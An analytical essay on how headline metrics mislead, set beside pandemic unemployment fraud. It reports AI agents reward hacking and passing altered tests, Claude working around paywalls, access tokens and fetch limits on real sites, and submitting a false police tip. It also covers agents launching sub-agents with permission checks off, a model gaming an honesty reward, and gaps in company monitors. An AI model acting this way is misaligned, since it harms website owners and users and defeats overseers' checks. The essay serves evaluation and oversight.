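Distillation most resembles the unemployment fraud of 2020 in how it uses identities. An impostor needed a list of stolen names, while a distiller needs disposable email addresses, payment cards and a way to disguise where requests come from. In both cases, each additional identity costs far less than it is worth. Real growth also hides the fake accounts, because a company that gains thousands of honest customers a day has no obvious reason to question a few thousand more.

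The same kind of check works on fraudulent claims and fraudulent accounts. California found suspicious claims by counting how many came from one address, and Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or timing. Anthropic can also ask suspicious users to prove their identity. It bans those who fail, though California's experience with ID.me suggests that some of them will be honest.

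A fraudulent AI account may bring in revenue, whereas an unemployment agency loses money on every false claim. A sales team therefore has little reason to question a customer whose card works. The company as a whole has more reason to, since a stolen card leads to a disputed charge, and a customer who uses the model's outputs to train a competing model may become a stronger rival. But those problems appear later and affect other departments.

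A company accused of using fraudulent accounts can also be a lawful paying customer. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they lawfully sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A request from Alibaba can therefore bring in legitimate revenue at one AI provider and be fraudulent at another.

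An AI company gets repeated chances to detect a distiller, who has to keep sending requests, whereas an impostor could collect a large backdated payment before anyone had seen the claimant do anything else. But account histories are less useful when a proxy network keeps replacing its accounts, or when a key is stolen and comes with an honest customer's history.

AI companies can also see what people do with the service. An agency had only a form with plausible details, while Anthropic can examine the requests themselves, as it did to recognise the repeated prompts. This is a large advantage, but it has limits. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, which on usage metrics looks like a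 very engaging product. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single conversation.

Some customers also use services that keep no record of their conversations. Businesses may have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic found a research platform that used such a service to hide requests from regions where Claude is not available.

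AI companies have a harder time repairing the damage. Banks could return some of the money stolen from Washington State, but returning the 151 million answers Alibaba received would not help them.

Mistakes would also be harder to detect. Honest claimants whose cards California froze knew that something was wrong and could complain. The US agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. This would usually harm the customer less than losing a month's benefits, but without complaints the company would lose the best evidence that its detection was making mistakes.

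### Did anyone take this traffic for success?

None of these reports or articles shows an AI company treating traffic from false accounts as a success. The idea is plausible, but so far it is inferred from how dashboards work. The lack of examples is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely publish their internal discussions of growth. OpenAI's misreading of its sycophancy results became public because the company wrote about it in detail and dozens of employees spoke to reporters.

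In the Global Times, Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, as a sign that Chinese models are gaining traction. In one week, usage of a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan model rose 379 percent to 14.7 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Nothing suggests that the rise was fraudulent. A free preview or a handful of very large users could easily explain it. But Twyman's law is a reason to find the cause before treating the rise as popularity.

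The distillation, hacking and influence cases were all detected, so they cannot show how much misuse remains in the growth figures. States' records of detected fraud had the same limitation. Anthropic also describes the ones in its September report as its most notable and novel, not as typical. It reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it started with institutions it already had reason to watch. Closely reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen accounts would give a better estimate, though even a careful reviewer might miss misuse by an account that sends six sensible questions a day.

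## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that finish tasks by unacceptable means

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies often judge agents by their completion rate, the share of tasks they finish. An agent can raise this rate by cheating, even when the customer and the request are legitimate.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop's delivery charge calculator. Ten automatic tests each check the charge for one sample order. The agent can fix the calculation, or it can write code that recognises the ten sample orders and returns the expected answers. Either way, the tests pass, the ticket closes and the completion rate goes up. But in the second case, real customers may still pay the wrong charge.

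Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. When an automatic test gives the score, a shortcut that passes scores as well as an honest solution and may be easier to find. Goodhart's law predicts roughly this for any test that is optimised this heavily.

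A hypothetical comparison of two models on the same 1,000 tasks shows how far the completion rate can mislead.

| Hypothetical results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved properly | 600 | 620 |
| Passed by cheating | 10 | 130 |
| Failed | 390 | 250 |
| Reported completion rate | 61% | 75% |
| True completion rate | 60% | 62% |

Cheating accounts for 12 of the 14 points of improvement in the reported rate. Cheating on a task can also do more harm than failing it, because somebody else usually takes over when an agent reports a failure, but nobody reopens a ticket that looks finished.

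Agents sometimes reach a correct result by unacceptable means. For example, an agent that needs a figure from a paid database may find a way to read it without paying. A reviewer who checks the figure will find nothing wrong, because the misconduct appears only in the record of the agent's steps.

### How often coding agents cheat

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated. It cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on a large set of mostly ordinary software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on a smaller set of hard problems from AI research, such as making a program run faster. On one of those problems it cheated every time. A likely reason for the higher rate is that the model could see how the research problems were scored.

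METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this behaviour, and it answered no each time. The cheating is therefore hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

Counts like these depend on someone recognising a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by taking programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. This is a denominator check in which the largest plausible number of genuine passes is zero.

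In one version, based on real bugs from open-source projects, the researchers altered a single test in each task. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. Anyone who saw that number without knowing about the altered tests would have thought GPT-5 was very good at fixing these bugs.

The method may count some honest behaviour as cheating, since a programmer who finds that the tests contradict the instructions might reasonably assume that the tests are right and the instructions are out of date. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less when they had an explicit way to stop and ask a human for help, so some of the cheating seems to have happened because the agent had no accepted way to give up.

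Companies have since replaced both models, so the rates do not describe current agents. The contrast between 0.7 and 30 percent will probably stay relevant for longer, because it suggests that the cheating rate on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vary in a similar way. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on the model, says Anthropic found through monitoring that the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. In coding tests where the testers wrote the start of the model's response, it took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The two measures cover different behaviour, and the testers presumably meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the test results don't show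 how often the model takes destructive actions in ordinary use.

The lower rate is also easy to misread, because an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. If each response had an independent 0.01 percent chance of getting round a restriction, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one case. The cases probably cluster in difficult tasks, though. In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic reported a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks".

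### Code that passes its tests and fails human review

An agent can also pass its tests without cheating and still write code that would be rejected by a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI agents to fix real bugs in three open-source projects. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025. METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

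Reviewers are not entirely consistent, so METR also showed the maintainers changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these. The estimate of one half for the agents uses that rate, rather than 100 percent, as its baseline.

On these figures, an agent that passes the tests on 60 percent of its tasks would satisfy a maintainer on about 30 percent. The maintainers' complaints included ordinary faults, such as badly written code and changes that broke something else. A completion rate can therefore be far too high even if the agent never cheats.

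The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected normally reads the comments and tries again. Newer models would probably also do better. But a company that relies on automatic tests doesn't give the agent a maintainer's comments either, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to the results such a company would get.

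### Workarounds on real websites

A coding agent that cheats on a test usually harms only the person who set the task, but agents that browse the web can also affect strangers. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including some that belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

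Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, or bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. The company withheld the names of most of the organisations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

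Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence". When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Customers often want persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is not much use. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages it. The agent then has to tell obstacles it may overcome, such as a broken link, from rules it should obey, such as a payment page, even though both stop it from getting the data.

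A completion rate counts a task as finished whether or not the agent used acceptable means. If an agent needs a paid document and reads it without paying, the task counts as finished. If it stops and reports that the document costs money, the task probably counts as a failure, although stopping was the right decision. A company that compared two agents on completion rate alone would prefer the one that read the document without paying.

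Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It considered them much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company briefed the White House on the cases that involved government sites and notified each agency. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

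Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, compares the Anthropic cases with incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while looking for information.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, visit randomly selected web pages, make up example tasks for them and carry out the tasks. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the tip form and falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune.

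The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and then searched the site's records and found it.

The police department said in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". It said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. It also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the case in the same week as its October report, which described the impact of such behaviour as minimal.

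The actual harm was very small because a spam filter on the police site stopped the tip before any detective spent time on it. Anthropic did not control that filter. If it had let the tip through, an officer might have followed a false lead or contacted a victim's family.

This case is a weaker example of persistence than the others, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude was blocked or had to work around anything. Its instructions were to invent a task for a page and perform it, and sending a tip is the obvious task on a page that asks for tips. The mistake was sending invented information to a real police site. The people who designed the exercise share some responsibility, because a random selection of live web pages was bound to include forms that nobody should fill in for practice.

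A simple completion check would have counted the run as a success because the agent chose a task, filled in the form and submitted it. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic saw the result and was pleased with it. It seems more likely that the run was one of a great many that finished without an error, so nobody had a reason to open it.

### What the monitors recorded

The clearest record from July is the one on the police website. The site's filter worked as intended, but it also removed the best chance of an early warning, because no officer in Philadelphia saw the tip and so nobody could ask where it had come from. In Washington State, by contrast, employers and workers who received letters about false claims could complain.

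Сизов reports that Anthropic discovered its new cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July. He takes this as a sign that the company did not know enough about what its software was doing at the time. The police heard nothing until October, regardless of what Anthropic's monitors registered on 18 July.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes automated monitors that the company ran over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. They were mainly designed to find cases where a model had broken out of its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, or exploited a misconfigured one, rather than anomalies that look like good news on headline metrics. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigured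 sandboxes that models had exploited, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

This search would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip. The search covered models that Anthropic had not yet released, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. It was also meant to be on the open web, so it had no sandbox to escape from.

Anthropic had also built a real-time classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones. When a model tries aggressively to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than reviewing old transcripts, but neither condition covers a form submitted by an agent that is supposed to have internet access.

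Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists reward hacking, which it describes as finding shortcuts to complete tests, among the safety evaluations the company ran before releasing the model. A model could do well on such an evaluation and still send a false tip, because the tip was not a shortcut.

The results of searches for more serious incidents depended heavily on where people looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents and announced them on 30 July. The company had used an AI agent to select the transcripts, and the agent missed a group in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The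 missing group contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

That was reassuring about break-ins but not about lesser problems. A month later the company reported the four new kinds of behaviour. Even if the Philadelphia run was among the 481 million transcripts, a search for unauthorised access to outside systems could have classed a submitted form as harmless.

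In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The suspension, also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), protects outside websites from the company's own tests, but customers' agents still use the live web. It also removes some useful evidence, because an agent may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. According to Сизов, Anthropic said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

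### Twice as many pull requests

Misconduct is only one reason to doubt a rise in an agent's output. Two studies of programmers compared a rise in output with what happened to the code afterwards, and neither found cheating.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had ordered them to double their output using AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they go into the product. In the first four months of 2025, before the order, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

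The 246 developers active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3, so new staff did not cause the increase. The measure management had chosen, which counted only accepted pull requests and included engineers who had produced none, rose even more, to 2.31 times its earlier level.

This kind of result should make an analyst suspicious. Managers had set a target, staff knew about it, and the number moved to meet it. Developers could have reached it by submitting careless work or splitting each change into two.

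The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This share is a good counter-metric for careless work, because if developers had been pushing through code that did not work, their colleagues would probably have had to revert more of it. The company therefore had reason to treat this gain as largely real.

The reverted share would not reveal split changes, because both halves of a sound change are sound. But splitting is unlikely to explain most of the increase. He and colleagues found that the order accounted for only a small part of the gain, and that most of it came as developers built up experience with the AI tools. Splitting requires no such experience, so it should have produced a jump soon after the order.

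A constant revert rate also hides growth in the number of reverts. If developers revert 2 percent of all pull requests, a team of 100 would have reverted about 42 a month before the order and 89 a month afterwards. Each reverted change may have caused a fault for customers before anyone removed it.

The extra output was also expensive. Spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period, so the tool's cost per pull request went from roughly $1.60 to $19. These amounts leave out a second AI tool and the time people spent reviewing. They may still be small beside a developer's salary, but a manager who saw only the number of pull requests would not know about them.

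### Fewer people reading the code

Reverts are a good warning only if somebody notices the faults, and human review is one way to do that. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people reviewed each other's code in more than 2,000 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The real share was probably higher, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

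People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces, the same as in early 2024. For those with traces, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused most of it.

Human review was rarest for the contributors the study calls fleet operators, who showed the strongest signs of automation. Across all the projects, the review rate for their work fell below 30 percent. It had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so others already tended not to check their work. Automation seems to have widened an existing difference.

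Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no trace of AI. The code may have had fewer faults, or reviewers may have had less time to read it. We cannot tell which from the revert rate, because it will also stay low if nobody reads the code closely enough to find the faults. This does not show that review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, but a company in the same position should track both its review rate and its reverts.

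### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later stages of software development. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They then compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers, before and after the adoption.

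The headline metric in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) was the number of commits, or saved changes to the code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with agents that work in conversation with the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. Releases, the finished versions made available to users, rose by only 30 percent.

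For a developer who used to make 100 commits for every ten releases, this means 280 commits for 13 releases. Each release now takes about 22 commits instead of ten. A software company that reported commits to its investors would show a 180% increase, but its customers would see only 30% more releases.

The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users, and these steps have not sped up as much as writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is well below 1 and means that neither can easily replace the other.

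The standard formula that economists use for this shows how strong the limit can be. If AI effort is A, human effort is H and both matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With A and H both at 1, output is 1. If A rises by 180 percent to 2.8 and H does not change, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

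Releases are also an imperfect measure of results. A developer may put more improvements into each one, so 13 releases could be worth over 30 percent more than the earlier ten. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. They found that developers were publishing moderately more new apps, but people's overall use of apps had not grown.

Total usage is a demanding test because people have limited time for apps. A better calendar app may replace a worse one, which would benefit its users without adding to the total. The figures are also recent, and people may take more than a year to discover a new app. Still, the usage figures don't support reading a near-tripling of commits as a near-tripling of useful software. The developers did write the additional code, so the commit count gave too favourable a picture without anyone cheating.

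## Ways to check good news, and what they cost

No single check would have caught both Washington's impostors and GPT-4o's flattery. The state could have found the impostors by checking who was filing claims, but a similar check on GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings would have found only real users giving their own opinions. Each of the seven checks in the table misses different problems.

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss | Main cost |
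|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided alarm | Sudden faults, such as double counting | Slow growth, or fraud inside a genuine surge | Time spent on false alarms |
| Denominator check | Counts too high to be true | Fraud that still fits under the ceiling | A few hours of analysis |
| Splitting growth by new and old accounts | Fake accounts | Stolen accounts and keys | Suspicion of honest newcomers |
| Counter-metric | Gains that hurt users | Harm that the second number does not register | Slower decisions |
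| Random audit of successes | Common failures that raised no flag | Very rare failures | Reviewers' time, users' privacy |
| Short hold | Losses that nobody can reverse | Anything the accompanying check cannot recognise | Delay for honest people |
| Reports from outsiders | Harm that happens elsewhere | Harm that victims do not notice | Staff to read and answer them |

### Alarms for rises as well as falls

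A two-sided alarm goes off by chance more often than a one-sided one. Suppose a company checks 200 metrics a day. Each varies independently and follows a normal distribution, and an alarm fires when a metric is more than three standard deviations from its average. The chance of straying that far in one particular direction is about 0.135 percent, so one-sided alarms produce

200 × 0.00135 = 0.27 false alarms a day

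and two-sided alarms produce 0.54. That is roughly 100 a year against 200. If an engineer needs half an hour to dismiss each one, watching for good news costs about 50 hours a year. The company could also keep the total at 100 by watching both directions with a threshold of 3.2 standard deviations instead of 3, which would make it only slightly slower to notice bad news.

Many real metrics move together, so a public holiday can set off 30 alarms at once. Extreme values are also usually more common than in a bell curve. The true number of false alarms is therefore likely to be higher.

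The bigger drawback may be that people stop paying attention. If a monitor raises 200 false alarms a year and four real ones, only about one alarm in 50 matters. Anthropic had this kind of trouble in 2026 with monitors that check its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag.

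A two-sided alarm alone would not have exposed the unemployment fraud. In March 2020 it would have fired across the country, and officials would have correctly explained that millions of people had lost their jobs. In such a case, the alarm is useful only if it prompts someone to check who is behind the rise.

Washington's published figures show what such a look could have found. New regular claims rose by about 38,000 between the week of 26 April and the week of 10 May. People in education filed 4 percent of the claims in the first of those weeks but accounted for a third of the increase. An analyst who noticed this could have phoned a few school districts to ask whether they had laid anyone off.

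### Lower ceilings and newer accounts

A denominator check takes little work, but it can miss a lot of fraud when many eligible people don't apply. If 420,000 people in a state could qualify for a programme and 150,000 of them apply, impostors can file another 270,000 claims before the total exceeds the number who could qualify.

Comparing claims with one employer's records reveals fraud sooner than watching the state total. At Western Washington University, impostors filed unemployment claims in the names of about a sixth of the staff. Those claims were a tiny part of the state's total, but the university could compare them with the number of people it had really laid off. An agency could ask the 50 largest employers in its state for their layoff counts each week, although in spring 2020 some of them had nobody in the office to answer.

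A chatbot company can estimate the most one person could type in a day and check usage against that limit. The check is weaker for programs that call a model, because they have no such natural limit. It can't detect sycophancy, because the users being counted are real.

Splitting growth by account age can help expose an anomaly when the total looks plausible. Suppose a company's traffic rises from 10 million requests a day to 12 million. Accounts older than a month contribute 0.2 million of the increase, and 3,000 newer accounts contribute the other 1.8 million, an average of 600 each. If a typical new customer sends 20, the company should find out what those 3,000 accounts have in common. The accounts used to distill Anthropic's models would have stood out this way at their busiest, but not when each sent six requests a day.

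The same split can also clear a gain of suspicion, as it did at the company that ordered its developers to double their output.

A school that signs up 5,000 pupils in one morning may look exactly like a bot network, so a company should not ban accounts based on the split alone. The method also fails when an attacker steals an old account. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of Anthropic's own report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or key against that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

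Such comparisons require the company to keep the requests. Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had agreements that it would store nothing. The commentator expects some heavily regulated customers to object or leave. Their objections are reasonable, because a hospital may be legally unable to accept the change and stored conversations can be stolen. But a company that stores nothing has to judge each request in isolation, and the typical distillation request looked harmless that way.

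### Counter-metrics and how they get gamed

Bing includes the counter-metric in the launch decision. Its overall score for an experiment weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, so a team cannot launch a change on revenue alone and check its effect on users later. *Introduction and Motivation* explains that revenue alone would favour covering the page with ads.

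But the second number has to change when the harm occurs. Return visits were a good check for Bing but misled OpenAI, because flattery brings people back. A better check for a chatbot would be a set of test questions to which the flattering answer is wrong.

Comparisons between users can mislead too. The same chapter reports that Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to keep paying. A manager who used cancellations as the counter-metric for a buggy release, and compared users who had seen the bug with users who had not, might conclude that the bug was good for business. An A/B test avoids this mistake because it assigns users to the release at random.

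A harder problem is that a counter-metric can become a target. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model added excessive disclaimers and caveats, which raised its honesty score without making it more honest. It had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not learned these habits.

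People do the same. If a call centre pays bonuses for answered calls and then adds a penalty for repeat calls, staff may start recording repeat callers as new ones.

The usual remedy is to keep at least one measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training environments in August, it modified the monitor so that training would not teach the model to evade it. But a developer who keeps a good measure of honesty out of training gives up a way to make the model more honest.

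### How many successes to review

A random audit of successes samples cases that look fine, such as paid claims, answers with a thumbs-up or finished tasks. It can estimate how many failures nobody suspected, without depending on a victim or witness to come forward.

If a share p of all cases is bad and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one bad case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one case in 1,000 is bad, 3,000 reviews give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad case. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p reviews, where p is the fraction of cases that are bad.

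| Share of bad cases | Reviews needed by a perfect reviewer | Reviews needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in 100 (low end of GAO's estimate of pandemic fraud) | 26 | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,300 (most common severe harm in the Claude study) | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

GAO's figure is a share of money, not of claims, so the first row is rough. A state could have done 26 reviews in a few days, though it would have needed a few hundred to estimate the rate with any precision. If the problem affects one case in 10,000, a team that stopped after 3,000 reviews would have a 26 percent chance of finding one.

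Random sampling hardly helps find the rarest harms. Anthropic's search for break-ins turned up only four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A random sample would have had to include more than half of the transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of catching even one of them.

Reviewers' mistakes are often systematic, although the right-hand column assumes they are random. A reviewer who does not recognise flattery as a problem will miss it in every conversation, and extra reviews will only make the false result look more certain. Planting some known bad cases in the sample is an easy way to check whether reviewers miss them.

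Reviewers can also flag good cases by mistake. If they wrongly flag 1 percent of good cases and one case per 1,000 is bad, 3,000 reviews produce about 30 false flags and three correct ones. The resulting flag rate of 1.1 percent could also occur with no bad cases at all if the reviewers were slightly more careless. A second, slower reading of the 33 flagged cases would resolve most of this uncertainty with little extra work.

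At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours, about three months of one person's work. An organisation can reduce the time by sampling conversations where it expects harm. If all of the harm falls in the tenth of conversations that involve personal advice, the rate there is one in 100, and 300 reviews are enough. But those are the conversations people would least want a stranger to read.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

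A short hold gives another check time to finish before money leaves the account or an agent deletes a file, but it detects nothing by itself. Washington's fraud software needed one day, so a two-day hold would have been long enough. Even a two-month hold would not have helped the software detect a well-prepared impostor.

Holding payments for checks also delays honest claimants. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 first payments a week, and 10,000 of them are false, at $5,500 each. If a two-day hold lets a check catch half of the false payments, the agency saves $27.5 million a week, but 90,000 honest claimants wait two more days for their rent money. Most of those claimants were not asked about the delay, though many people would consider the trade fair.

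Holding only part of the payment is gentler. An agency could pay the most recent week at once and hold the backdated weeks until the check is done. An honest claimant would have something to live on in the meantime, and an impostor would get a few hundred dollars instead of several thousand. California moved in this direction in September 2020, when it stopped paying backdated weeks automatically.

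Every hold also needs an end date and a quick way to appeal. California's freeze on benefit cards had neither, and honest people waited for months.

With AI agents, the hold can last less than a second. The real-time classifier that Anthropic built in August blocks a suspect action before it runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an earlier incident that shows why this timing matters. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

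No automated monitor covered those agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. According to the summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, current controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks.

### Reports from outside

Banks, employers, relatives and researchers noticed many of these failures before the organisation responsible did. Their reports are easy to collect but take a lot of work to handle well. An agency that cannot answer its fraud hotline will record few complaints, which may look like good news. It should therefore track how many reports go unanswered as well as how many arrive.

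Outside reports can also be used to test a monitor. Suppose a monitor has found 1,000 bad cases, and outsiders independently report 50, of which the monitor had already found 40. It seems to catch about 80 percent, so the true total is probably near

1,000 × 50 / 40 = 1,250

Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. It assumes the two catches are independent. Monitors and people both tend to notice the most blatant cases, so the method will usually underestimate how many cases both have missed.

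OpenAI has published a result of this kind for the system that monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. How encouraging this is depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 incidents, a monitor that misses almost one in ten would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 30. The result also covers only incidents conspicuous enough for a busy employee to notice.

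### What AI companies monitored in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were using models to read far more than people could. For ordinary chats, the main aim is to learn about behaviour without exposing individuals. Anthropic's Clio tool has a model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the chats. This protects privacy reasonably well but makes rare harms harder to see, since a group of three people may be too small to show without identifying its members.

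Published error rates for such tools are few and, like the one in Anthropic's study of harmful conversations, hard to interpret.

Companies have published more about how they watch their own agents. OpenAI monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them during deliberate tests, and none set off an alert at the highest level. Anthropic's August report describes much less even monitoring coverage.

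| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share that a monitor read |
|---|---|
| Model outputs with visible reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, unevenly |

In the first two rows, the monitor saw only the model's output, not the request. A second stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers. The commentator points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

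The risk of missing an incident depends on its length. If the monitor samples each request separately, it has a 63 percent chance of reading at least one request in a run of 500, but only a 2 percent chance in a run of ten. Even then, the request it reads may be a harmless step. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so the lowest rates may be out of date. It also acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

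The office of U.S. Rep. Casar of Texas pressed Anthropic in a letter to say which periods, models and types of test its first review of 141,006 runs had included, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. These were the right questions, because a fourth incident was in a group the review had left out.

These monitors look for misconduct, not suspicious good news. But they check successful runs as well as failed ones, so they could catch an agent that finished a task by cheating. They do this for the companies' own staff, so a customer who runs agents on live websites has to arrange the equivalent.

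Monitors can also produce false good news. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology blocked nothing sent by the roughly 50,000 contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, so anyone counting these contractors' flags would have found none, just as if they had all behaved perfectly.

Anthropic later had a model check the stored text of about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. After setting aside deliberate testing, the company had 62 left and found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The gap would have been easy to find. An alarm for unusually few flags might have caught it, and a weekly test message meant to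 trigger the filter would have caught it too.

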